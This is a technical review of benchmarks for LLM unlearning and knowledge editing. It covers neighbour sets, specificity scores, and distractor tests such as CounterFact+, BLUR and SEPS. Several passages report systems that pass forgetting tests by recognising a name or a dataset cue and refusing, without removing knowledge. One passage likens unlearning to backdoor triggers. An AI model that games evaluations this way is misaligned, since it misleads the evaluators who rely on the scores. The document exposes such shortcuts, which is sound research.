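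Part of the margin also comes from expressing losses as a share of the starting score. When Chang and Lee repeated the comparison with reworded questions, same-form neighbours again lost a larger share than different-form ones. But the same-form group started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617, and after gradient ascent the two groups had almost the same score, 0.310 against 0.313.

If shared wording caused the damage, the rewording should have removed most of the gap. Chang and Lee accept that related meaning plays a part alongside shared syntax. Questions of the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact, so a method that suppresses ten birth dates may weaken the model's recall of birth dates in general.

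Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU's invented authors, but their printed scores do not support this. Under three of the four methods, same-form questions lost less than questions about other authors (35% against 42% for gradient ascent), and under NPO the losses were equal. Each set had only 34 questions. They also argue that form matters more than resemblance between entities, because same-form questions about companies, products and fictional characters lost even more than those about people. But the printed scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three decimals in all four non-human categories, which suggests an error in the table.

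SUITE partly supports this. Neither same-form questions nor tiers 6 to 15 were in LKF\*'s training set, so they can be compared fairly. Same-form questions lost a larger share than tiers 6 to 15 under GradDiff, NPO, PDU and JensUn, about the same share under RMU, and nothing under JensUn++. But tier 0 lost the largest share under all six methods. Chang and Lee could not have found this because their targets were whole people, so every fact about a person was part of the target. Sentence form is a source of damage that topic-based tests miss, but the evidence does not show that it matters more than being about the same entity.

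Same-form questions are more clearly useful as training data. Chang and Lee added ordinary training on one of three neighbour sets: same-form questions, questions about the same profession, or questions about related people. Scores on same-form questions averaged 0.41 after training on that set and about 0.30 after training on either of the others. Training on same-form questions did as well as training on related people on questions about the same profession (0.36 for both), and slightly worse on questions about related people (0.33 against 0.35).

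### Neighbours chosen by links

Links between encyclopedia pages can identify neighbours without anyone having to judge how close two topics are, such as Chernobyl and Challenger. In *Opt-Out*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) chose 20 targets from Wikipedia's most popular pages. Among the people whose pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it, the ten with the most page views over three years became its neighbours. Some people were neighbours of several targets, so there were 144 in total rather than 200. GPT-4o then wrote as many questions as it could from each paragraph of their pages, for a total of 90,954 retain questions.

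The method takes little effort, is repeatable and finds the related entities that SUITE lacks, but it also leaves out a good deal. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, give the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. Varchi's page links to the page on Florence, which does not link back, so a rule that requires mutual links excludes the city, as would the restriction to people. Yet a model that is losing the fact that Varchi was born in Florence may well lose something about Florence too. Ranking by page views also favours famous people, whose facts appear so often in training data that they may be harder to damage.

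Bushipaka and colleagues started instead from WPU, a dataset that takes its targets from little-viewed pages and follows links in only one direction. They added people of the same profession and wrote the new questions in a similar form to the forget questions. For each forgotten answer, their test also includes three basic questions about that answer. A model made to forget that the bookseller Adrienne Monnier lived in Paris, for example, should still know basic facts about Paris. They conclude that a retain set with only one kind of neighbour balances forgetting and retention less well than a mixed one.

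RWKU also selects neighbours by their direct connection to the target. Chang and Lee adapted their rule for related people, which requires mutual links between pages, from RWKU and *Opt-Out*. Bushipaka and colleagues place RWKU's neighbours in a group that includes birthplaces, relatives and schools, and note that the benchmark has no neighbours chosen by profession. RWKU also has no set chosen by sentence form, so if a method damaged the model's recall of birth dates in general, the neighbour questions would reveal it only where they were about birth dates.

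A knowledge graph records how two things are connected, which a hyperlink does not. It stores facts as triples, each an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Varchi, born in, Florence). *GONE* (2026) sets the task of removing one triple while preserving other facts around the same entities. A graph allows systematic tests of those other facts, which a list of linked pages does not. The tests depend on the graph being accurate. Peleg and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark whose graph came from a language model, because target facts could end up in the retain set and facts worth keeping in the forget set.

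### How neighbour sets go wrong

Target facts get into the retain set most easily when the neighbours are close. *Opt-Out* requires each neighbour's page to mention the target, and GPT-4o was instructed to write questions covering the whole page. Unless someone removes the questions about the target, training teaches the model to retain facts it is supposed to forget. Chang and Lee's own example comes close to this. With J. K. Rowling as the target, their sample question about Emma Watson asks for her first lead role, and the answer is Harry Potter.

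A forget set can also wrongly include facts that the model should keep. In LKF, the 20 forget questions about Challenger include one about which NASA centre runs the shuttle programme. This is general knowledge about NASA, so a method that correctly kept it would lose marks for failing to forget.

SUITE instructs the question writer not to name the target or a direct synonym in the tier questions. This prevents obvious leaks, but a question can still depend on the target without naming it. For example, "How many space shuttles did NASA lose in flight?" would be allowed, although answering it correctly requires knowing about Challenger. The rule for same-form questions is stricter and also excludes the crew, the investigation and the booster manufacturer.

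Using language models to write the questions introduces its own errors. SUITE's instructions for same-form questions warn against asking for a voyage's official designation when the answer is just a description such as "maiden voyage". Yet their worked example asks for the mission designation of the Titanic's last crossing and gives "Maiden voyage" as the answer. Copying a sentence form onto an unrelated subject tends to produce strained questions like this one, which may partly explain why the original Llama answered only 36% of the set. A question that the original model already gets wrong cannot reveal a loss, so Chang and Lee discarded such questions. They also discarded any that GPT-4o could not answer without the source passage, but this second filter favours well-known facts and may hide damage to obscure ones.

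When a word has several senses, a method may suppress the word instead of the subject. Peleg and colleagues examined ten questions that use "Challenger" in another sense, including the ocean trench and the Dodge car. After training on LKF\*, the RMU model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" with a small c, it gave intelligible answers, though often wrong ones. JensUn inserted parts of its refusal into six of the ten answers when the word was capitalised and into two when it was not. RMU's score on the full lexical set fell only from 70% to 56%, because that set also covers other words.

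RMU and JensUn++ both scored zero in tier 0, where the questions name the shuttle and therefore contain the word "Challenger". Only the lexical questions let a tester tell the two failures apart. RMU failed wherever the word appeared, so its zero is little evidence about the shuttle in particular. JensUn++ neither refused nor produced gibberish on any of the ten questions about other Challengers, and its lexical score did not change, but it refused when asked when the shuttle first flew. It had extended the refusal from the disaster to the vehicle.

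## Specificity scores in knowledge editing and what they miss

Most tests of knowledge editing check only neighbouring subjects that share the old answer. The practice comes from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. It contains 21,919 false edits, such as changing the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The original model gives these false answers a low probability, so a high probability after editing must come from the edit.

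Each edit comes with ten neighbourhood prompts, which are unfinished sentences about other people or things for which the old answer is true, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". In Darrieux's record, the ten prompts cover only eight people, because the politician François Bayrou appears in three of them. The right answer is always French, so a model that answered "French" to every question would pass. A model that had lost every other fact about Darrieux would also pass, because none of the prompts is about her.

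### Scores that compare two answers

Meng and colleagues score the neighbourhood prompts in two ways, using only the probabilities that the edited model gives to the old answer and the new one:

- The Neighbourhood Score is the share of prompts on which the old answer is more probable than the new one.
- The Neighbourhood Magnitude is the old answer's probability minus the new answer's, averaged over the prompts.

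Suppose the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue also changes the model's predictions about Montesquieu:

| Next word after "The native language of Montesquieu is" | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Latin | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All other words | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The edited model would now answer Latin. It still passes the Neighbourhood Score, because French is more probable than English. The Neighbourhood Magnitude falls from 0.65 to 0.15 but stays positive, so it doesn't show that the answer is now wrong.

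Even before an edit, the model's most probable next word is usually neither the old answer nor the new one. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues ran the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on neighbourhood prompts from a variant of CounterFact. The old answer beat the new one on 89.3% of the prompts, but it was the model's top choice on only 21.3%. So on at least two thirds of the prompts, the model passed while ranking something else first. Many of these top choices are probably harmless, such as an article or another name for the same thing, but the score would be no lower if they were wrong.

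### The locality score on zsRE

The other standard test uses zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues took 10,000 records from it, each with a fact to edit, a paraphrase of that fact and one unrelated question, such as who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. The locality score is the share of unrelated questions for which the edited model's top choice is correct.

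GPT-2 XL's specificity score on zsRE was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods. KE, an editor that trains a second network to predict the weight changes, scored highest. Yet on CounterFact, KE cut the Neighbourhood Score from 78.1% to 30.9%, while ROME cut it only to 75.4%. Meng and colleagues conclude that zsRE's score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because zsRE's questions come from a huge range of possible facts and the damage mostly affects related subjects.

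The answer key is also a poor guide to how the model answered before editing. Liu and colleagues had another language model judge Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 2,000 of the unrelated questions, and only 33% agreed with the key. Even when they agreed, the key's exact wording was the model's top prediction just 0.5% of the time.

Many papers avoid such low scores by using teacher forcing, which feeds the model the reference answer piece by piece and counts how often the model predicts the next piece. But once the model has seen "Massachusetts", it can guess "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Llama's teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on the others. Because the score differs so little between known and unknown facts, it will hardly fall when the model loses a fact.

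### Putting the edit before the question

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) showed that an edited model could do well on CounterFact and still have serious side effects. In one example, the editing method ROME changed a model's location for the Louvre to Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

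Their benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore places the edit statement before each neighbourhood prompt. The Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still French. They tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new fact while limiting how far each weight can move. Every test involved a single edit. The Neighbourhood Scores for GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, were:

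| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond that of the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The unedited model's score also drops, possibly because language models tend to favour words they have just read. This drop accounts for most of the drop with fine-tuning and over 40% of the drop with ROME. Subtracting it still leaves a large drop for ROME and MEMIT, which was almost invisible on CounterFact alone. The subtraction is a rough correction, since the effects of the extra sentence and the edit may not add up. Dividing by the unedited model's score on CounterFact+ gives the same order, with fine-tuning keeping 86% of that score, MEMIT 63% and ROME 52%.

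The new test also changes which method scores best. On CounterFact, MEMIT leads while ROME and fine-tuning tie, but on CounterFact+ fine-tuning is clearly ahead. With GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning also moves to first, from last on CounterFact (0.71, against 0.76 for ROME and 0.77 for MEMIT) to first on CounterFact+ (0.38, against 0.14 for ROME and 0.32 for MEMIT).

This is not a good reason to prefer fine-tuning, because its edits are weaker. When Meng and colleagues tested GPT-J on rewordings of the edited prompt, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 47.9% of cases after constrained fine-tuning and 99.1% after ROME. An edit that often fails when the wording changes is also less likely to affect other subjects.

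### Comparing all the probabilities

To detect changes in words other than the old and new answers, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues introduced Neighbourhood KL Divergence:

NKL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P\*(w))

Here P is the unedited model's probability for the next word, P\* is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the Montesquieu example, only French and Latin contribute:

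0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.55) ≈ 0.877 − 0.120 ≈ 0.76

The shift to Latin now affects the score. There is also no need to subtract a control, because both models read the same prompt.

For GPT-J, moving from CounterFact to CounterFact+ raised the divergence about fivefold with ROME (from 0.0000035 to 0.000018), elevenfold with MEMIT and 1.6-fold with fine-tuning. The ranking of methods reversed under the Neighbourhood Score, but it does not always reverse under the divergence. With GPT-2 XL, MEMIT still has a slightly lower divergence than fine-tuning on CounterFact+.

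These values are too small to be the sum in the formula. On the same CounterFact+ prompts, the Neighbourhood Magnitude fell from 0.11 for the unedited GPT-J to −0.12 after ROME, a shift of 0.23. Pinsker's inequality limits how far probabilities can move for a given KL divergence, so a shift of 0.23 requires an average divergence of at least 0.23²/2 ≈ 0.026, over a thousand times the printed 0.000018.

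The code probably averaged over the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries, instead of summing. Multiplying the printed values by 50,000 would give about 0.9 for ROME and 0.5 for MEMIT on CounterFact+. These are estimates because the paper mentions averaging over prompts but not over the vocabulary, and the printed values can safely be compared only with one another.

Liu and colleagues report KL divergence on the usual scale, together with a score that is easier to interpret. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most probable next words that are still among the top k after the edit. With k = 1, it gives the share of prompts on which the model's top choice stays the same. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and varied the strength of the term that protects existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The results on CounterFact neighbours were:

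| Protection | Old answer beats new (%) | KL divergence | Top choice unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Strongest | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| Usual | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| Weakest | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

With the weakest protection, the top choice changed on a quarter of the prompts, but the two-answer score fell by only 2.2 points. That score still ranked the settings nearly correctly, but the differences in score were too small to be much use.

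On zsRE, editing with the weakest protection changed the model's top choice on 71% of unrelated questions, yet teacher-forced accuracy rose from 38.5% to 42.9%. The 2,000 edits with short answers may have made the model's own answers more like those in the answer key.

This experiment somewhat favours the new scores, because it measures how closely they follow a term that itself penalizes change in the model. A fairer test is whether a score ranks editing methods consistently across datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on both CounterFact and zsRE. When they ranked the methods by how many top choices stayed unchanged, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was −0.09 when they used the two-answer score on CounterFact and teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE.

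Top-k overlap also has limits. It covers only the first word after the prompt, and a change in that word may be harmless. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, left the top choice unchanged on 97.7% of CounterFact neighbours, although its two-answer score was 5.9 points below the unedited model's. Its edits succeeded only 18.0% of the time, so the overlap was probably high because WISE changed so little.

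### When the edited subject appears in the prompt

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, investigated why mentioning the edited subject does so much damage, testing 1,683 edits one at a time. Their Distract Neighbourhood Score uses the same kind of prompt as CounterFact+, and their Relation Score covers other facts about the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a Relation Score prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is", and the model passes if it gives the true colour a higher probability than "New York".

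They used GPT-4 to remove prompts whose answers the edit might legitimately change, such as a man's birthplace after an edit to his citizenship. The table gives the percentage of prompts that GPT-J passed, with and without the repair described below.

| Model | Neighbourhood Score | Distract Neighbourhood Score | Relation Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
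| ROME with repair | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| MEMIT with repair | 81.4 | 47.4 | 34.7 |

After being edited with ROME, the model failed 88% of the prompts about other facts, while its ordinary Neighbourhood Score fell by only two points. The high failure rate agrees with the heavy losses of same-subject facts in RippleEdits.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. Attention consists of many units called heads. After an edit, some heads in the middle and upper layers give too much weight to the subject's name, so the edited fact dominates the prediction.

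They first copied the edited model's attention outputs into the original model, six layers at a time. This lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.74 percentage points, compared with 5.26 for the whole edit, although ROME does not alter the attention weights. Across prompts, larger changes in attention to the subject correlated with a higher probability of the wrong answer, at about 0.5.

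The best evidence comes from the reverse experiment. Restoring the original attention pattern in ten consecutive layers of the edited model cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54% on one test and 90% on the other. Restoring only the attention to the last part of the subject's name worked about as well, so the improvement does not come merely from undoing a large part of the network's computation.

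Wang and colleagues' repair adds a penalty while the editor computes the new fact. The penalty applies only to attention heads that attend to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit, and it pulls them back towards their original pattern. With ROME on GPT-J, the repair recovered 60% of the loss in the Distract Neighbourhood Score but only 23% of the loss in the Relation Score. Success on reworded versions of the edited prompt fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. They suggest that an edit may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, which would explain why correcting attention does not restore more of that knowledge.

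Excessive attention to the subject can also make an edit look more successful than it is. A model that produces the new answer whenever it sees the subject's name will pass tests on the edited prompt and its paraphrases without having learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests for this with negated questions, for which the new answer is wrong, and concludes that most of the apparent success comes from such shortcuts.

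### Questions with several right answers

CounterFact edits replace one answer with another, but some edits should add an answer and keep the existing ones. A model that learns that China has hosted the Winter Olympics should still list France and South Korea as hosts. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (Ma, Ling and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEAK, a benchmark for such edits with 1,962 false additions and 993 real ones. Each edit comes with a list of the existing correct answers and two lists of false ones, one related to the new answer and one unrelated to it.

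PEAK measures how far the edit displaces the right answers:

forgetting = 1 − (1 − F) × min(1, C)

The forgetting score is 1 − (1 − F) × C, where F is roughly the share of right answers that are less probable than the most probable false answer after the edit, and C is the mean probability of the right answers after the edit divided by their mean before it. If four of ten right answers fall below a false one and the mean probability of all ten halves, forgetting is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A matching noise score rises when false answers overtake the least probable right answer or gain probability. Ma and colleagues dropped answers that were out of order before the edit, so both scores start at zero on the edited question.

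LLaMA-2-7B scored 94.4% for locality on unrelated prompts after being edited with ROME. But forgetting was 93% with related false answers and 84% with unrelated ones. Noise was 82% with related false answers and 52% with unrelated ones.

A model can score 93% on forgetting without losing 93% of the right answers, because one false answer that becomes very probable can outrank all of them. Raising the new answer's probability also lowers the probability of other words. If it rises from 0 to 0.4 and every other word loses 40% of its probability, forgetting is 0.4 even though the old answers keep their order. That shift alone would not raise the noise score, so the 82% noise score is clearer evidence of damage.

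The lists also contain errors. In the example that Ma and colleagues print, the false answers for Winter Olympics hosts include Japan and Russia, which have both hosted the Games.

Their repair adds terms that keep the right answers above the false ones, stop the right answers from losing probability and stop the false ones from gaining it. With ROME, it reduced forgetting from 93% to 43% and noise from 82% to 20%. Most of the drop in forgetting comes from giving the editor the existing answers. When ROME received the full list as its target, forgetting fell to 50%, but noise fell only to 65%. The repair also trained against the related false answers used in the test, but noise with unrelated false answers fell too, from 52% to 14%, so the benefit extends beyond the answers it trained on.

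### Letting the model write its own answer

Most of these scores use the model's probabilities, but users read the text it generates. The usual evaluation relies on teacher forcing and ignores everything beyond the length of the reference answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared it with one closer to ordinary use, in which the model wrote until it stopped by itself and another language model judged the result. Under this second evaluation, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, while earlier work reported about 96%.

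Many errors came after the model had given the right answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. In an experiment with ROME on Llama-3-8b, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when only the stopping rule was changed to let the model write past the reference length.

Locality held up well after a single edit, but not after 1,000 edits made one after another:

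| Method on Llama-3-8b | Locality, usual evaluation (%) | Locality, free generation (%) | Edit success, free generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.7 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 74.3 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.2 |

WISE looks fairly safe under the usual evaluation but very damaging under free generation. GRACE, which keeps its edits in an external memory, has perfect locality, but only 2.2% of its edits work. The average locality under free generation is 22%, but it falls below 3% when GRACE is excluded.

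Teacher forcing can be even more misleading for models that reason before they answer. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model that received a photograph of a library at UNAM, a university in Mexico, and an edit stating that the building was Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit appeared almost perfectly successful. When the model could reason freely, it correctly identified the library and rejected the edit. *CRANE* therefore uses a language model to judge an edit's success and locality.

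### Scores in use in 2026

Several papers from 2026 still use the older scores. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports neighbourhood success on CounterFact and locality on zsRE. *MuEdit* (2026) also scores zsRE locality by whether the model's top prediction is correct on unrelated samples.

Other papers compare the edited model with the original, which avoids the problems with the answer key. *MetaKE* (2026) counts a zsRE prompt as preserved if the top prediction is the same as before the edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) requires the response to stay the same, and *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to unrelated text questions for models that also process images. *Rethinking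 Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tests whether the original answer keeps its probability on prompts independent of the edited fact. But a test that uses only unrelated prompts cannot detect the loss of other facts about the edited subject, and GPT-J's scores fell most on those facts.

The names of the scores vary too. *MetaKE* uses "specificity" in the usual sense, while *MuEdit* uses it for the success of the edit itself, so a model with a high specificity score in *MuEdit* may have lost much unrelated knowledge.

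## Benign questions that mention the forgotten subject

CounterFact+ exposed damage from knowledge editing by placing the edit before a question about something else. The distractor test applies the same idea to unlearning. The tester takes a question the model should still answer and adds a distractor (a word or whole question from the target) that doesn't change the correct answer. For example, a question about what a keloid is (a kind of scar) might include "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option. If the unlearned model loses more accuracy than the unmodified model does on the same altered questions, the extra loss is collateral damage. SUITE's questions about other things called Challenger are a mild version of this test. Peleg and colleagues twice saw the NPO model bring up the shuttle disaster in reply to one of these questions.

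Separate forget and retain questions cannot detect this kind of damage. If every forget question mentions the forgotten subject and no retain question does, a system can score perfectly on both by recognising the subject and withholding the answer, without removing any knowledge. The scores don't show how it would handle a harmless question that mentions the subject. Thaker and colleagues, who first demonstrated the problem systematically, argue that the usual design rewards algorithms that merely sort questions into two classes.

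### Two authors in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues combined pairs of TOFU questions into single prompts, with one question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. In one prompt, the questions were who was born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, forgotten) and who was born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, retained). A model retrained without Abilov did not name him but still named Ampomah, so it is possible to forget one author and still answer the question about the other.

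They tested three methods on the version of TOFU that removes 20 authors: gradient ascent, preference optimization (DPO, which teaches the model to say it does not know) and ECO. ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a classifier to recognise questions about the authors to be forgotten, then scrambles the numerical form of any question the classifier flags before the model processes it.

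Preference optimization and ECO both scored well on ROUGE-L when the prompt contained only the retained question. When the prompt also mentioned a forgotten author, both scored much lower, mostly because they treated the whole prompt as forbidden and refused. On the Abilov prompt, preference optimization produced "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO's classifier mistakenly treated that whole prompt as allowed, and the model named both authors.

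Gradient ascent kept nearly the same score in both settings, though it started lower. This is weak evidence that the method is selective, because Thaker and colleagues scored only the answer about the retained author, so a model that answered both questions would have scored just as well.

### A virus among the wrong options

Their other experiment replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used for WMDP unlearning. They first removed 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been a correct answer to some of them.

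The unmodified Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 in college biology, leaving it close to chance. RMU-LAT, a variant that trains against disturbances in the model's activations to make the forgetting harder to undo, scored below chance in every category. Virology accuracy fell less under RMU, but only because it was already low.

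### Passing the usual tests by spotting the subject

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a simple filter can pass TOFU, because almost every question or its answer contains the author's full name. Their filter searches the question and the model's response for the name of any forgotten author and replaces the response with an apology if it finds one. It blocked every forget question when the forget set covered 2 or 10 authors. With 20 authors, it missed one question in 400, where only a surname appeared. It never blocked a retained question.

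The filter achieves almost perfect unlearning by TOFU's main scores, even though the model still retains all its information about every author. The filter would fail on the paired prompts because it would delete Ampomah's name along with Abilov's.

ECO passed WMDP's test partly because the testing software accidentally gave its classifier a cue. In the first version of the preprint, the classifier was trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the texts supplied for unlearning. The software opens each prompt with a line that names the topic, such as college biology. The retain topics generally had "college" in their names and the WMDP topics did not, so the classifier learned to use that word to sort the questions, and did so perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance.

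A classifier can also do well without such an accident. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple one on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. It scored 31.7% on hazardous biology, almost the same as RMU's 31.2%, and kept 49.4% in virology, where RMU kept 25.9%. Its overall MMLU score was three points below RMU's. But these results depended on training with questions in the test's format. When they trained the classifier on WMDP's articles instead, it could not tell the test questions apart at all.

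### BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with Thaker's, turned both experiments into a benchmark called BLUR. It covers TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and an older benchmark for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books. BLUR pairs each forget question with a retain question in the same prompt. The retain questions for Harry Potter come from ten other fiction series, and those for WMDP from seven college subjects. Hu and colleagues score the reply by how much it repeats of the answer the unmodified model gives when asked only the retain question.

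Scores on combined prompts were often less than half those on retain questions alone. Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods retain little when a prompt mixes the two kinds of knowledge, but they did not report the unmodified model's scores on the combined prompts. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) later reported this control for WMDP, along with results for two more methods. SCRUB, in the table below, trains the model to match the original on retain texts and differ from it on forget texts.

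| Model | Retain question alone | Combined prompt | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Zephyr-7B | 1.00 | 0.238 | 24% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.234 | 0.056 | 24% |
| NPO | 0.188 | 0.057 | 30% |
| NPO + KL | 0.196 | 0.032 | 16% |
| SCRUB | 0.334 | 0.104 | 31% |
| GradDiff | 0.330 | 0.021 | 6% |
| RMU | 0.563 | 0.129 | 23% |

The unmodified model loses three quarters of its score just because it has two questions to answer. Several of the sample answers in BLUR break off in mid-sentence, so a length limit probably contributes. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SCRUB and RMU keep about the same share of their scores as the unmodified model, or more. These methods do serious damage, but most of it already appears when the retain question is asked alone. Only GradDiff and NPO with a KL penalty clearly cause a larger loss than the two-question format accounts for.

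BLUR's multiple-choice test replaces wrong options with terms drawn from a long list instead of always using "SARS-CoV-2". In one algebra question, a wrong option becomes "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. RMU's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed within two points of their earlier scores or improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forgotten terms improbable, which makes it easier for the model to reject wrong options that contain them.

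### Scoring the answer and the silence together

A test that scores only the retained answer overlooks a model that gives away the forgotten one. A test of forgetting alone has the reverse problem, since a model can pass by refusing everything. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, combine the two:

separability = max(R − F, 0)

Each prompt contains a retained question and a forgotten one, in either order. The model's result is R − F, where R is its average score on the retained question and F is its average score on the forgotten one. A model with an R of 0.8 and an F of 0.3 gets 0.5. A model that refuses everything gets zero, as does one that answers both questions equally well. A low result can therefore mean damage or poor forgetting, so measuring damage also requires looking at R.

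Jeung and colleagues applied ten existing methods to TOFU. When the model had to forget two authors, the five methods that push it away from the right answer all scored below 0.04, while the five that teach it to say it does not know scored between 0.16 and 0.28. When it had to forget 20 authors, no method scored above 0.15.

Models trained with gradient ascent and retain training tended to answer both questions, which may also explain why gradient ascent looked so stable in Thaker's experiment. Models trained to say "I don't know" had learned behavior that suited single questions. When given two retained questions, they answered the second worse than they answered a forgotten question on its own. When given two forgotten questions, they revealed more in answering the first than when it was asked alone.

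Jeung and colleagues paired a forgotten question with a retained one, in both orders, and trained the model to refuse the forgotten question and answer the retained one. This raised separability considerably, to 0.55, and the model could still tell the two kinds apart in prompts with up to eight questions. However, the training prompts closely resembled the test prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle other forms of distractor.

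### Forgotten words as accidental triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning does something similar by accident. Unlearning trains the model to produce disrupted activations on the forget texts, so common words in those texts become triggers and also disrupt the model's answers to harmless questions that contain them.

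Dang and colleagues' repair is to add a little random noise to one layer of the original model during training, when they compute what the altered model should match on harmless text. The noise is meant to make the altered model less sensitive to small shifts, including those that a trigger word causes. They tested the repair on Zephyr-7B with "SARS-CoV-2" as the inserted option.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the inserted option | The same, after the repair |
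|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| DPO + squared-error penalty | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

The theory behind the repair promises less than these results. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that the noise cancels a trigger's effect is about

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + s))

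η is the variance of the shift caused by the trigger, ν is the variance of the added noise, and s is how sensitive the model's loss is with the trigger present, relative to without it. The probability is about 0.35 when η equals ν and s is 1, and it can never exceed one half. Adding noise improves accuracy on the altered questions up to a point, after which accuracy falls again. The repair also weakens the forgetting, since the repaired models relearned the hazardous material faster than the others.

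Dang and colleagues find that preference methods such as NPO are much more fragile than RMU, but BLUR suggests the reverse. On the same base model, NPO with a KL penalty lost 26 points in Dang and colleagues' test and gained two in BLUR's. The results may differ partly because BLUR picks terms at random, and many of them may be too rare in the forget texts to act as triggers.

The size of RMU's loss varies as well. It was about 28 points in Thaker's experiment, 11 in BLUR, 9.5 in Dang's and 4 in a later test by Ling and colleagues. RMU has a setting for how far it pushes the activations on forget texts, and Dang and colleagues show that larger values make the model more vulnerable to the inserted option. Each RMU result therefore applies to the settings used in that test.

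### RA² and its three test sets

The newest repair, RA² (Ling and colleagues, October 2026), pulls the activations on forget texts towards activations from harmless text, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. It stores 5,000 activations from harmless Wikipedia text, chosen to be far apart, as anchors. For every word in the forget texts, training pulls the word's activation towards a weighted average of the few nearest anchors. As in RMU, a second term protects the activations on harmless text.

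Ling and colleagues test the result on MMLU questions with three kinds of distractor:

- In MMLU Perturbed, a term from the forgotten subject replaces one wrong option, as in the keloid example.
- In WMDP→MMLU, the prompt opens with a complete WMDP question, including its options and its answer. An MMLU question follows, and only the answer to that counts.
- In Bio-MNCP, the MMLU question follows a one-line label, either "Context label: general biology" or "Context label: biosecurity risk". The sample question is about accounting. The main score is accuracy under the risk label.

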